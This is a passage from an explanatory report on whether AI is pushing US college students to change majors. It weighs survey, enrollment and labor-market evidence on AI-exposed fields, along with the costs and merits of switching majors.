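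The effect is statistically significant and growing, but Light calls it "economically modest". It is much smaller than the fall in computing because it describes the average relationship across 52 fields. Some of it comes from a decline in English and other writing-heavy subjects that began long before ChatGPT. The decline in computer science is more recent. Its share of enrollment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in twenty years. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* puts the drop in computer science classes at about 4.6% at the average college.

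These figures count course enrollments, and many students in programming courses major in something else. That may be one reason the 4.6% drop is smaller than the Clearinghouse's 8.1% drop in majors. Course enrollments also include students who have not declared a major, so the fall in computer science is not just a result of students declaring later.

Light also points out that AI could affect enrollment in opposite ways. It may make students doubt that a skill will be valuable at work, but it also makes the coursework easier, which could attract students to the same fields. The small decline is the net result of both effects, and the data can't show the size of each.

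Light's results are closer to Goldman's than to EIG's headline, because they show a recent shift away from exposed fields. But they also support EIG's view that the shift has had little overall effect, since students were still spread across fields in much the same way three years after ChatGPT's release as before it.

### Two million changes and small movements in enrollment

These shifts are tiny compared with the number of changes that students reported. Taken at face value, Gallup's 16% applied to some 15 million undergraduates would mean

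0.16 × 15,000,000 = 2.4 million

students who had changed major because of AI. That is about 44 times the loss of 54,000 students in computing. It is only a rough comparison, because the 16% comes from an opt-in sample and does not cover certificate students, but no reasonable correction would close a gap of that size.

Both figures could still be right, because one counts every student who changes major and the other reflects only the net rise or fall in each major. If 200 students leave computer science for biology and 180 move the other way, 380 students have changed majors, but computer science has lost only 20.

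The periods also differ, since Gallup asked whether students had ever changed majors, while the enrollment figures cover one year. If the 2.4 million changes were spread evenly over the three years after ChatGPT's release, there would have been 800,000 a year, still about 15 times the net loss in computing. Students can also move between majors in the same broad category, such as from history to philosophy, without changing that category's total.

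Enrollment in a major depends on more than students who change:

change in enrollment = students starting in the major + students switching in − students switching out − graduates − students leaving college

Computing enrollment could have shrunk even if no student had changed majors because of AI. In CRA's departments, the clearest change was a 12.9% drop in new majors. High school students who once would have chosen computer science and now choose engineering affect the enrollment counts, but they would not be part of Gallup's 16% because they have not changed majors.

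So neither the fall in computing nor the small size of the net changes shows whether the 16% is accurate, but the net changes are too small for a mass movement in one direction. If a tenth of the 2.4 million had left computing and nobody had replaced them, the field would have lost 240,000 students, more than a third of the roughly 660,000 it had at four-year colleges in fall 2024.

Gallup's results also imply that around 310,000 students moved into technology because of AI, about 13% of the 2.4 million who changed majors for that reason. If that many did move into technology, an even larger number must have left, or far fewer new students must have started. Otherwise, many of the reported changes were not formal changes of major, or did not happen.

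If the American Academy of Arts and Sciences repeated its study of 2017 entrants for students who entered in 2022 or later, the results would show how many left computing, where they went and how many others took their place.

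## Are graduates of AI-exposed majors finding fewer jobs?

Computing graduates are less likely to find full-time work than they were in 2022, and the drop has been much smaller for graduates in the fields least exposed to AI. Employers have also hired fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work that AI can do or speed up. The students' fear therefore has some basis, at least in computing. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to these declines, because interest rates, remote work and a general slowdown in hiring also affected young workers in the same years.

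### Outcomes by major

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, designed the study closest to the students' question. They score each major's AI exposure by the jobs its graduates took before ChatGPT's release. They compare graduates before and after late 2022, using a dataset that links college records to later jobs and earnings. They measure employment and pay at fixed points after graduation, how long graduates take to find a first job, and how often they switch jobs.

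Orr and colleagues also test whether graduates fare differently when their majors lead to jobs that AI mostly helps people do rather than jobs where AI mostly does the work itself. They also compare majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed jobs with majors that leave graduates safer alternatives. If AI is the cause, a graduate trained only for programming should have more trouble finding work than one whose degree also leads to teaching or sales. The abstract of the June 2026 draft describes these tests without giving results, so the most direct comparison with published numbers comes from journalists.

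The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) draws on ten years of surveys in which American universities ask new graduates whether they are working, unemployed or in graduate school. Between 2022 and 2024, the share working full time fell by 6.6 percentage points in the fifth of fields most exposed to AI and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth, which includes education, philosophy and civil engineering. The drop was 5.1 points larger in the most exposed fields, a difference of about one graduate in twenty.

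For the class of 2025, The Economist had data from only 13 universities. At those universities, full-time employment among graduates in the most exposed fields fell from nearly 70% to 55% in three years, after holding steady before ChatGPT. The other 45% include part-time workers and graduate students as well as unemployed graduates. Some of the fall may come from graduates who stayed in school because jobs were scarce.

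A larger problem is that the most exposed fifth includes computer science, computer engineering and information science. The slump in technology hiring would probably have hurt these graduates even without AI, so a comparison that excludes the computing majors would be a better test.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the US central bank, tracks unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27. Its newest figures by major are for 2024. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, reports a rate of 7.0% for computer science, the fifth-highest of the 73 majors. Anthropology had the highest rate at 7.9%, followed by computer engineering at 7.8%. Skinner adds that the rate was at least 7.7% for fine arts and 6.6% for physics.

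Small gaps in this ranking mean little. If a survey reached 500 graduates of a major and found 7% unemployed, the margin of error would be about ±2.2 points, enough to move the major many places. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticizes the attention given to an earlier edition of the ranking, which put computer science at 6.1% and computer engineering at 7.5%.

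Unemployment is also only one measure of graduates' job prospects. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a preliminary analysis by the research firm Burning Glass found that prospects for young computer science graduates had clearly worsened but were still better than for graduates of most other majors. This is consistent with the New York Fed's figures, because graduates in other fields more often take jobs that don't require a degree. Skinner reports that in 17 majors, more than half of recent graduates were likely to be in such jobs.

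Eckhardt and Goldschlag likewise found that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the most. The vast majority of young computer science graduates still worked in computing and mathematical occupations in 2023 and 2024, and the share had fallen by less than one percentage point since before the pandemic. Jobs could still be scarce. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that graduates may stay unemployed longer to hold out for work in their field, rather than move to another occupation.

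### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely cited evidence compares occupations rather than majors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. It follows the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using the same task scores as Eckhardt and Goldschlag.

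Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed occupations were therefore 19% below the level they would have reached if they had kept pace:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Conversable Economist (2026) describes the same split in customer service and software development. Before ChatGPT, employment in these occupations rose almost in unison across age groups. Afterward, it fell for workers under 30 but leveled off or kept rising for older workers.

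Press reports often give 13% or 16% for this study because earlier versions led with a calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, such as a company shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. That method produced 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasize the simpler comparison without this adjustment, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. Of the six-point rise in the headline figure from 13% to 19%, two points come from the change in method and four from a widening gap. Their current estimates with the adjustment point in the same direction but are less precise.

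Of every 100 jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. Young people held nearly as many jobs as before, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs, but fewer of their jobs were in occupations like software development. Employment across all ages in the sample grew by about 6%, so young workers fell behind older ones.

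The decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave or lose their jobs than in 2022, and starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure. For students, this means the main difficulty is getting a first job.

Brynjolfsson argues that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain through experience. To test whether the way people use AI matters, the study uses data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The data separate automation, where people hand a task to the model, from uses where the model helps them do the task. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 50, the difference was under one point. Uses where the model helped people do the task were not linked to falling employment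 among young workers.

This is the study's strongest evidence that AI plays a part, because the effects of a general slump would not obviously be concentrated among young people in jobs where AI does the work. It is still a correlation, and those occupations may have something else in common that explains it.

The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. It shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations.

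| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. It is hard to decide whether to adjust for education. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, it could have hurt occupations that need a degree for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller, adjusted gap would be more accurate. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These two explanations are hard to separate with these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates.

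The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, with a range of 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the payroll sample was 13.2 points over a comparable period. That sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole country, so the 19% is a poor estimate for all young American workers.

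### Government records and firms that adopt AI

Lee Tucker, who co-wrote *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoided some of these sampling problems in a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by using government records that match employers with their employees. The paper groups jobs by industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

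Tucker's figure is smaller than 19%, but it covers an earlier period, a slightly different age group and industries rather than occupations. Because Tucker groups workers by industry, a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a young programmer at a construction company as less exposed, which probably blurs the comparison. Two such different sources both show a decline, so it is unlikely to be limited to ADP's clients.

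The fall in employment again followed a fall in hiring. *You’re (not) Hired* reports that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate is relative to the number of young workers employed, so it can recover even if there are fewer openings than before. For example, an industry that has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 17.6 a year, the rate is still 20%, but there are 12% fewer openings.

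Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole drop, because few employers could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have held back hiring in anticipation, but other events in late 2022 could also have contributed.

Two Harvard researchers, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, compared junior hiring at firms that adopt AI with junior hiring at firms that don't. Like Tucker, they found that fewer people were entering junior roles. In an article posted by Ohio State University (2026), Maasoum says graduates of mid-tier universities are "hit the hardest" because they cost a fair amount to hire but are less skilled than graduates of very prestigious ones. If so, job prospects may depend on a student's college as well as their major.

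Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't links hiring more directly to AI use, but firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that is already cutting costs may both buy AI tools and stop hiring juniors, so the tools would appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. Other firms may hire less because they expect to use AI later, which would make the effect look too small.

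### The case for other causes

Many economists accept that young graduates are having a harder time but doubt that AI is the main reason. Their best argument is timing. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT. Employ America says that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years, including a period when businesses reported only minor use of AI, and that the majors most exposed to AI did not consistently have the worst unemployment.

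Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the earlier decline but argue that it was mostly the end of a pandemic boom. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back to its 2018–2019 level, and it then fell about another 17 points. The further fall is good evidence that the labor market wasn't just returning to normal, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

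Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, challenge the idea that AI displaces young workers in particular. According to The Economist, they found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the decline began before ChatGPT was released. Google sells AI and would benefit from this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. Advertisements are also a less direct measure of hiring than payroll records, which count people who were hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they are less likely to fill.

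#### Remote work

Deming suspects the cause is remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. Researchers at the New York Fed reached a similar view, attributing 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rise was modest, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025 for graduates under 29, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

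In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work shrinks the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But the economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as possible to payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement seems to come more from the data than from the method.

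The New York Fed and Stanford results may also describe different periods. The New York Fed compares unemployment with the years before the pandemic, so its estimate includes any effect of the large shift to remote work that came before ChatGPT. Remote work could explain much of the earlier rise in unemployment, while AI contributes to the gap that has opened since.

#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Tucker estimates that they could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment, or 3 of the 12 points.

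Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that interest rates played almost no role, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss some of the damage that higher rates did to technology companies and other office employers.

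#### Weak hiring in general

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes new graduates' difficulty finding work to a labor market in which employers hire little and workers stay in their jobs. New graduates suffer most because they don't already have jobs. The institute finds weak hiring across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and notes that only 2.3% of young graduates work in the information sector.

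A general slowdown could also produce a misleading link with AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would reduce their number of young workers especially quickly. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for that age group are more volatile. Weak hiring probably explains a good part of graduates' difficulties, but it doesn't explain why young workers in exposed jobs have done worse than their peers elsewhere.

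AI therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, but none of these studies shows how much. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, similarly says that AI's effect on total employment is likely small and that the tough market for recent graduates "may be partly due to AI".

### Did the class of 2026 fare worse?

The summer of 2026 should have been a good time to see whether AI was keeping many graduates from finding jobs, because companies were using AI more widely than before and a new class was looking for work. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class's unemployment rate could be the highest in years.

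Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such spike. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly employment survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group.

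The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two points, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some evidence that unemployment was related to remote work.

The latest New York Fed figures also improved. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* put it at 5.7% in the first quarter. The rate is still well above its March 2019 level of 3.6%.

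These results conflict less with the payroll evidence than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so entry-level programming jobs can disappear without raising unemployment much. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't typically require a degree rose from 41.5% in the first quarter to 42.5% in the third. That increase is small and may not be due to AI, but it is a reason not to judge the job market by unemployment alone. The monthly survey also includes few recent graduates in any one occupation, so it could miss serious trouble in a field like computing.

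National totals also do not rule out harm to particular groups. Fortune (2025) describes a study by researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution that found no broad disruption from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see no sign of widespread job loss, but workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of their sample, so even a large decline among them would barely affect the total.

Announced layoffs look more alarming. Encoura's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that US employers announced nearly 444,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026 and attributed 23% of them to AI, or about 102,000 cuts (17,000 a month). The AI count depends on the reasons employers give, and AI may be a more flattering reason than falling sales or earlier overhiring. It also covers workers of all ages, while the main problem for young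 people is a lack of openings.

### Do students worry about the right majors?

Students' concern about AI matches the job evidence best in technology. The table compares the share of students in the Gallup–Lumina survey who had considered changing majors because of AI with what is known about graduates' jobs. Unemployment rates are for 2024. A dash marks a missing survey figure.

| Field | Considered changing | Evidence on graduates' jobs |
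|---|---|---|
| Technology | 70% | Computer science: 7.0% unemployed. Computing was in the most exposed fifth, where full-time work fell 6.6 points |
| Humanities | 54% | Philosophy was in the least exposed fifth, where full-time work fell 1.5 points |
| Engineering | 52% | Computer engineering: 7.8% unemployed. Civil engineering was in the least exposed fifth |
| Natural sciences | 34% | Physics: 6.6% unemployed |
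| Social sciences | – | Anthropology: 7.9% unemployed |

The survey's fields are too broad to show differences between majors. For example, it groups all engineering students together, although computer and civil engineering students face very different job prospects. Some computer engineering students may also have appeared under technology.

Physics graduates had nearly the same unemployment rate as computer science graduates, although natural science students were only half as likely as technology students to have considered changing majors because of AI. These findings are compatible, because a major can have high unemployment for reasons unrelated to AI. The change in a major's job prospects since 2022 is better evidence of AI's effect than their level, and full-time work fell much more in computing than in the least exposed fields.

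The level of unemployment also matters, however, to a student deciding what to study. Students who said they had changed majors because of AI most often moved to the social sciences. Anthropology is only a small part of that field, but a student who left computer science for anthropology would have moved to a major with slightly higher unemployment. Encoura, which provides enrollment research to colleges, concludes that students' instincts "largely align" with the labor market. That conclusion is reasonable for technology but too generous about the majors students moved to.

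### Vocational students

Vocational students were the most likely to have considered changing majors because of AI, at 71%, but they are also the hardest group to compare with job data. The New York Fed's data cover only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and most vocational students are working toward a lower credential. The closest evidence comes from occupations that employ few college graduates.

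Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Employment in these occupations grew overall but fell in the most exposed ones. The gap between more and less exposed occupations extended to workers up to age 30, an older age than in the full sample. A few years of experience may therefore protect these workers less than it protects college graduates.

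*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree. Unemployment among graduates in these occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, with about the same increase in every age group. The decline among workers without a degree is less surprising given that 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, and many exposed jobs are in office and administrative support.

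The Economic Policy Institute, by contrast, thinks AI is probably not driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, who are less exposed to AI on average. But exposure varies widely within that group. Bookkeepers, receptionists and file clerks are highly exposed, while construction workers are not.

A vocational student training for office work therefore has good reason to worry, much more than one learning to weld. The mix of students in the survey could explain part of the 71%. Many people train for a trade through certificate programs, which Gallup's AI results leave out, so a relatively large share of the vocational students surveyed may have been in fields like accounting or computer support. A breakdown by program would test this. If future welders and electricians were as worried as future bookkeepers,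 the evidence on jobs would not explain their level of worry.

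## Is changing major a good response, and what are colleges offering?

Changing major is most likely to help students who do it early in college, while most of their credits still count, and who choose a subject that would suit them even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong. If a late change adds a semester, the student needs a lasting rise in pay to cover the cost. No study yet shows whether students who changed major because of AI do better than similar students who stayed. Gallup's survey can't show how they fare after college, because everyone in it was still enrolled in October 2025.

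### What a change costs

When students at US colleges change majors, some of the credits they have earned no longer meet a requirement and count only as electives, or not at all. The Hechinger Report calls changing majors "a huge contributor" to extra coursework. It cites an estimate by the advocacy group Complete College America that bachelor's graduates take 15 more credits than they need on average, about a semester of full-time study. WHYY's *The high cost of switching college majors* cites the group's figures that a bachelor's degree takes an average of 4.4 years at research universities and 4.8 years elsewhere. These averages include students who transferred or failed courses, so they don't show how much time a change of major adds.

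EAB's *How late is too late* draws on records of more than 78,000 students and concludes that changing major does not necessarily delay a degree. EAB's *Major Switching Myths and Facts* (2019) groups students by the term in which they settled on their final major. Graduation rates were 80% or higher for nine of the eleven terms, and 70% and 74% for the other two. But this analysis covers only students who had completed at least 60 credits, half of a typical bachelor's degree. Because it leaves out anyone who changed major and dropped out before then, it can't show that changing is harmless.

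College Board's *Is changing majors a good idea?* recommends changing majors for students who are struggling or have found a better fit, and tells them to consider the cost of extra time. It also cites NCES for the claim that four in five students change majors, but NCES's national study found that about one in three do so within three years.

How much a student loses by changing major depends mainly on how much the two majors overlap. A student who moves from computer science to statistics can usually keep the mathematics and programming courses, but one who moves to nursing may have to start again with biology, chemistry and a fixed sequence of clinical courses.

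### The pay gain needed to cover an extra semester

Suppose a semester's tuition and fees come to $6,000, and that without the change the student would have started a $50,000 job half a year earlier. Leaving out taxes, financial aid and part-time earnings, the extra semester costs

$6,000 + $25,000 = $31,000

Lost pay makes up four-fifths of this, so even a student with free tuition would pay a high price. To recover the cost over n years, with an interest rate of r, the new major must raise yearly pay by

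cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table uses an interest rate of 4%.

| How long the higher pay lasts | Gain needed per year | Share of a $50,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $6,963 | 13.9% |
| 10 years | $3,822 | 7.6% |
| 40 years | $1,566 | 3.1% |

Pay differences between majors can be larger than this. Research on recessions by Blom, Cadena and Keys found that a typical recession put about 5% of students in a different major, and an earlier version of the paper estimated that this shift raised average pay by 1.35%. These figures imply that the majors gaining students paid roughly a quarter more than the ones losing them (1.35% ÷ 5% = 27%).

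A student who leaves computer science is leaving one of the better-paid majors, so any gain would have to come mostly from better odds of finding a job. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of graduates working full time fell about 5 percentage points more in the fields most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. A 5-point better chance of a $50,000 job is worth $2,500 a year, too little to recover the cost in ten years. A 15-point advantage would be worth $7,500 a year and would cover the cost in about five. Even the 5-point advantage is worth having if the change adds no time and the new major doesn't lead to lower pay.

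### Moving to a field less exposed to AI

The best evidence for moving to a field like nursing comes from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), which averaged five sets of AI exposure scores for 863 occupations and compared the averages with pay. Health care practice, which includes nurses, pharmacists and therapists, had the most occupations with above-median pay and low exposure. That combination was most common in jobs that usually call for an associate degree or skilled training, such as dental hygienist and plumber, so a student may not need a bachelor's degree to find such work. Average exposure was highest in jobs that usually require a bachelor's.

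The main weakness of this advice is that exposure scores differ on which jobs AI will affect. Steele and Cruz list the top-ranked occupation under each of six methods.

| Basis of the score | Year | Most exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Human skills that are hard to automate | 2017 | Telemarketer |
| Suitability of tasks for machine learning | 2018 | Mechanical drafter |
| Wording of AI patents | 2020 | Wastewater treatment operator |
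| AI applications matched to human abilities | 2021 | Genetic counselor |
| Tasks a language model could automate | 2024 | Telephone operator |
| Actual use of Claude and ChatGPT | 2026 | Database warehouse specialist |

The 2017 scores rated low-paid jobs as the most exposed, but in the four newest sets of scores, exposure rises with pay. A student who had followed the 2017 scores might have chosen well-paid analytical work, which newer scores rate as highly exposed. Health care is not safe under every method either, since at least one rates genetic counselors as exposed.

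Averaging the scores reduces the influence of any one odd method, but it can't correct a mistake that all the methods share, such as underestimating how quickly AI improves. Steele and Cruz's own scores use data from mid-2025 and rest partly on judgment. For example, Steele and Cruz assume that AI could do 5% of any task that nobody in the data had used Claude for.

Nursing also has limited room for new students. Programs need qualified teachers and supervised hospital placements, which are expensive to add, and Conzelmann and colleagues found that the costliest majors did not expand measurably when employers wanted more graduates. If a program is full, a student who switches into it takes a place that another applicant would have had, so the advice may help that student but can't work for everyone. If colleges did add many places, larger graduating classes could eventually hold down pay,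 as in the cobweb model.

### Staying and learning to use AI

The argument for staying is that a person who does the remaining part of a job can become more valuable when AI does the rest. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a formula for an analyst who writes reports with the help of software:

reports = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A is the software's contribution, H is the analyst's time, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. A negative value means the work needs both, and a value close to 1 means the software can do almost all of it. With 10 units of each, the result is 10 reports. The table shows what happens when AI doubles the software's contribution to 20. The first row gives Steele and Cruz's results, and the second follows from the same formula.

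| | Analyst hard to replace (ρ = −1) | Analyst easy to replace (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the same analyst time | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Analyst time needed for the original 10 reports | 6.7 | 1.8 |

If clients want only ten reports, the analyst loses a third of the work in the first case and more than four-fifths in the second. If reports become cheaper and clients order 33% more, the hard-to-replace analyst stays fully employed, while the other analyst would need orders to rise by 48%.

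Staying in a major is therefore a better choice in fields where people need skill to use AI and where lower prices bring in more customers. Steele and Cruz found that, among jobs with heavy Claude use, pay was up to $7,000 a year higher where people use it for help than where they hand over whole tasks. This doesn't show that learning to use AI raises pay, because the jobs differ in other ways. But the pay difference is consistent with the payroll evidence, in which employment of young workers grew less where people handed tasks to AI.

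Students can't easily tell from their coursework which kind of job they are training for. Burton Baecker, an accounting major at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that AI could do much of the classwork, and he added finance as a second field. Casey Evans, interim dean of American University's business school, said accounting firms were still recruiting heavily and could not find enough students. Evans has an interest in filling business courses, but AI's ability to do accounting homework is weak evidence that accountants will lose their jobs. Finance may not be much safer, because Steele and Cruz also rate it as more exposed than most fields.

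Staying in a computing major has not always made it easy to find a job. Gecker and Sanders report that Ben Aybar, a 2025 computer science graduate of the University of Chicago, applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview. Aybar then started a master's degree and found part-time work advising companies on AI. This suggests that AI skills can bring in some work but don't guarantee a first job.

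Employers also put less weight on AI skills than students might expect. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 Gallup–Lumina survey of 2,500 US employers, 30% considered the ability to use AI tools "very important" in entry-level workers, compared with just over half for technical or job-specific knowledge. *In AI Era, Employers Want Workers With Human Skills* (Palmer, 2026) cites Lumina's Courtney Brown as saying that expertise in today's tools could be obsolete within a month. A student who stays in their major should probably use AI to learn the field more deeply, not treat skill with a particular tool as a substitute for that knowledge.

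### Choosing broad skills over a specific trade

If nobody can predict which jobs will change, students can choose skills that are useful in many jobs. Brown University's president, Christina Paxson, said at a panel on the future of higher education that communication and critical thought were probably more important than learning to code in Java. Gecker and Sanders also interviewed Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio who switched from business analytics to marketing to develop critical thinking and interpersonal skills, but kept analytics as a minor.

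Research on workers gives this view some support. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) studied people in routine occupations. Generalists were more likely to leave, and their pay then grew about as fast as that of similar workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists mostly stayed, and their pay grew more slowly. *The Hedgehog's Curse* (Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro, 2022) found in US and Norwegian data that workers with more specialized knowledge lost more earnings after losing a job.

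Barany and Holzheu (2025) found in French and US data that specialization makes people more productive in a suitable job but less likely to find one. General skills seem to hold their value better when an occupation declines, while specific skills are valuable as long as demand lasts. A nurse, for example, is highly specialized but suffers little from it as long as hospitals keep hiring. These studies measure workers' skills and jobs, not their college majors, so they don't show whether a particular student should leave engineering for history.

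Employers in the survey seem to favor broad skills. Communication was "very important" to 83% of them, civil discourse to 69% and critical thinking to 68%. But 68% said it was easy to find entry-level workers who communicate well, so that skill may not make an applicant stand out. Critical thinking was scarcer, and 48% of employers found it difficult to hire for.

An earlier survey of 1,030 employers, commissioned by the college association AAC&U, also found that liberal education matches what employers want, according to PHENND's *New National Survey Finds Strong Employer Confidence in Higher Education*. Neither result is a reason to choose a particular major, because students can learn to think critically in physics as well as in philosophy. A major that sounds more human can also be exposed to AI. Steele and Cruz cite marketing copy as an example of work where chatbots easily replace people,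 so Timperman's analytics minor is a sensible precaution.

### What happens when new students adjust their choices?

Advice to one student ignores what happens when many others follow it. Smeets, Tian and Traiberman (2025), in *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), modeled a whole economy to study this. They used Danish records from 1996 to 2019, which include the ranked list of programs that each college applicant submitted. In the model:

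1. Students choose a field by weighing expected lifetime income against their interest in the subject. Their grades and high school courses limit which fields they can enter.
2. They graduate with a mix of abilities that depends partly on their field.
3. Each year, they stay in their occupation or pay a cost to move to another.
4. Pay in each occupation adjusts to the number of workers and to employers' demand.

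Smeets and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in a field's expected lifetime income increases entry into that field by 0.92%. Most students who respond to a change in expected income choose a similar field. Of the students who turn away from information technology when its expected income falls, 27% choose engineering and 21% choose business administration, but fewer than 1% choose nursing and related health programs. American students have also moved from computing toward engineering.

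Fields also differ in how easily graduates can leave a declining occupation. When pay in an occupation falls by 1%, the share of business graduates who leave it rises by 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for graduates of nursing and related programs. Health care may be the safer choice on current forecasts, but a nurse would have more trouble moving to another occupation if those forecasts were wrong.

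Smeets and colleagues simulate AI by starting with the Danish economy of 2018 and changing each occupation's productivity according to its AI exposure. They then compare the long-run results for college graduates under three rules.

| | Fields fixed | Current admission limits | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who choose a different field | 0% | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| Change in average lifetime income | +13.3% | +15.4% | +24.6% |
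| Graduates who lose income | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |

Under Denmark's current admission limits, a small share of students choose differently, which adds 2.1 percentage points to the average income gain. Removing the limits would add much more, but a good part of that has little to do with AI. Nearly 20% of students would switch fields without the limits even if there were no AI shock, because many of them already wanted a field they couldn't enter. The largest gains would go to people who would otherwise have earned the least, since the limits mostly keep out applicants with lower grades.

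These results support making more room in popular programs, but the model leaves out the cost of extra places and assumes that every student graduates. The income gains depend on how much productivity Smeets and colleagues assumed AI would add, so they are not a forecast of AI's effects. Total output rises by 28.2% with fixed fields and 29.0% with free choice. This difference is much smaller than the difference in graduates' incomes, which implies that graduates gain partly at the expense of workers without a college education.

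The model applies best to students who have not yet started college. It leaves out lost credits and extra semesters, so it is little help in deciding whether someone halfway through a degree should change majors.

### An experiment that could test better information

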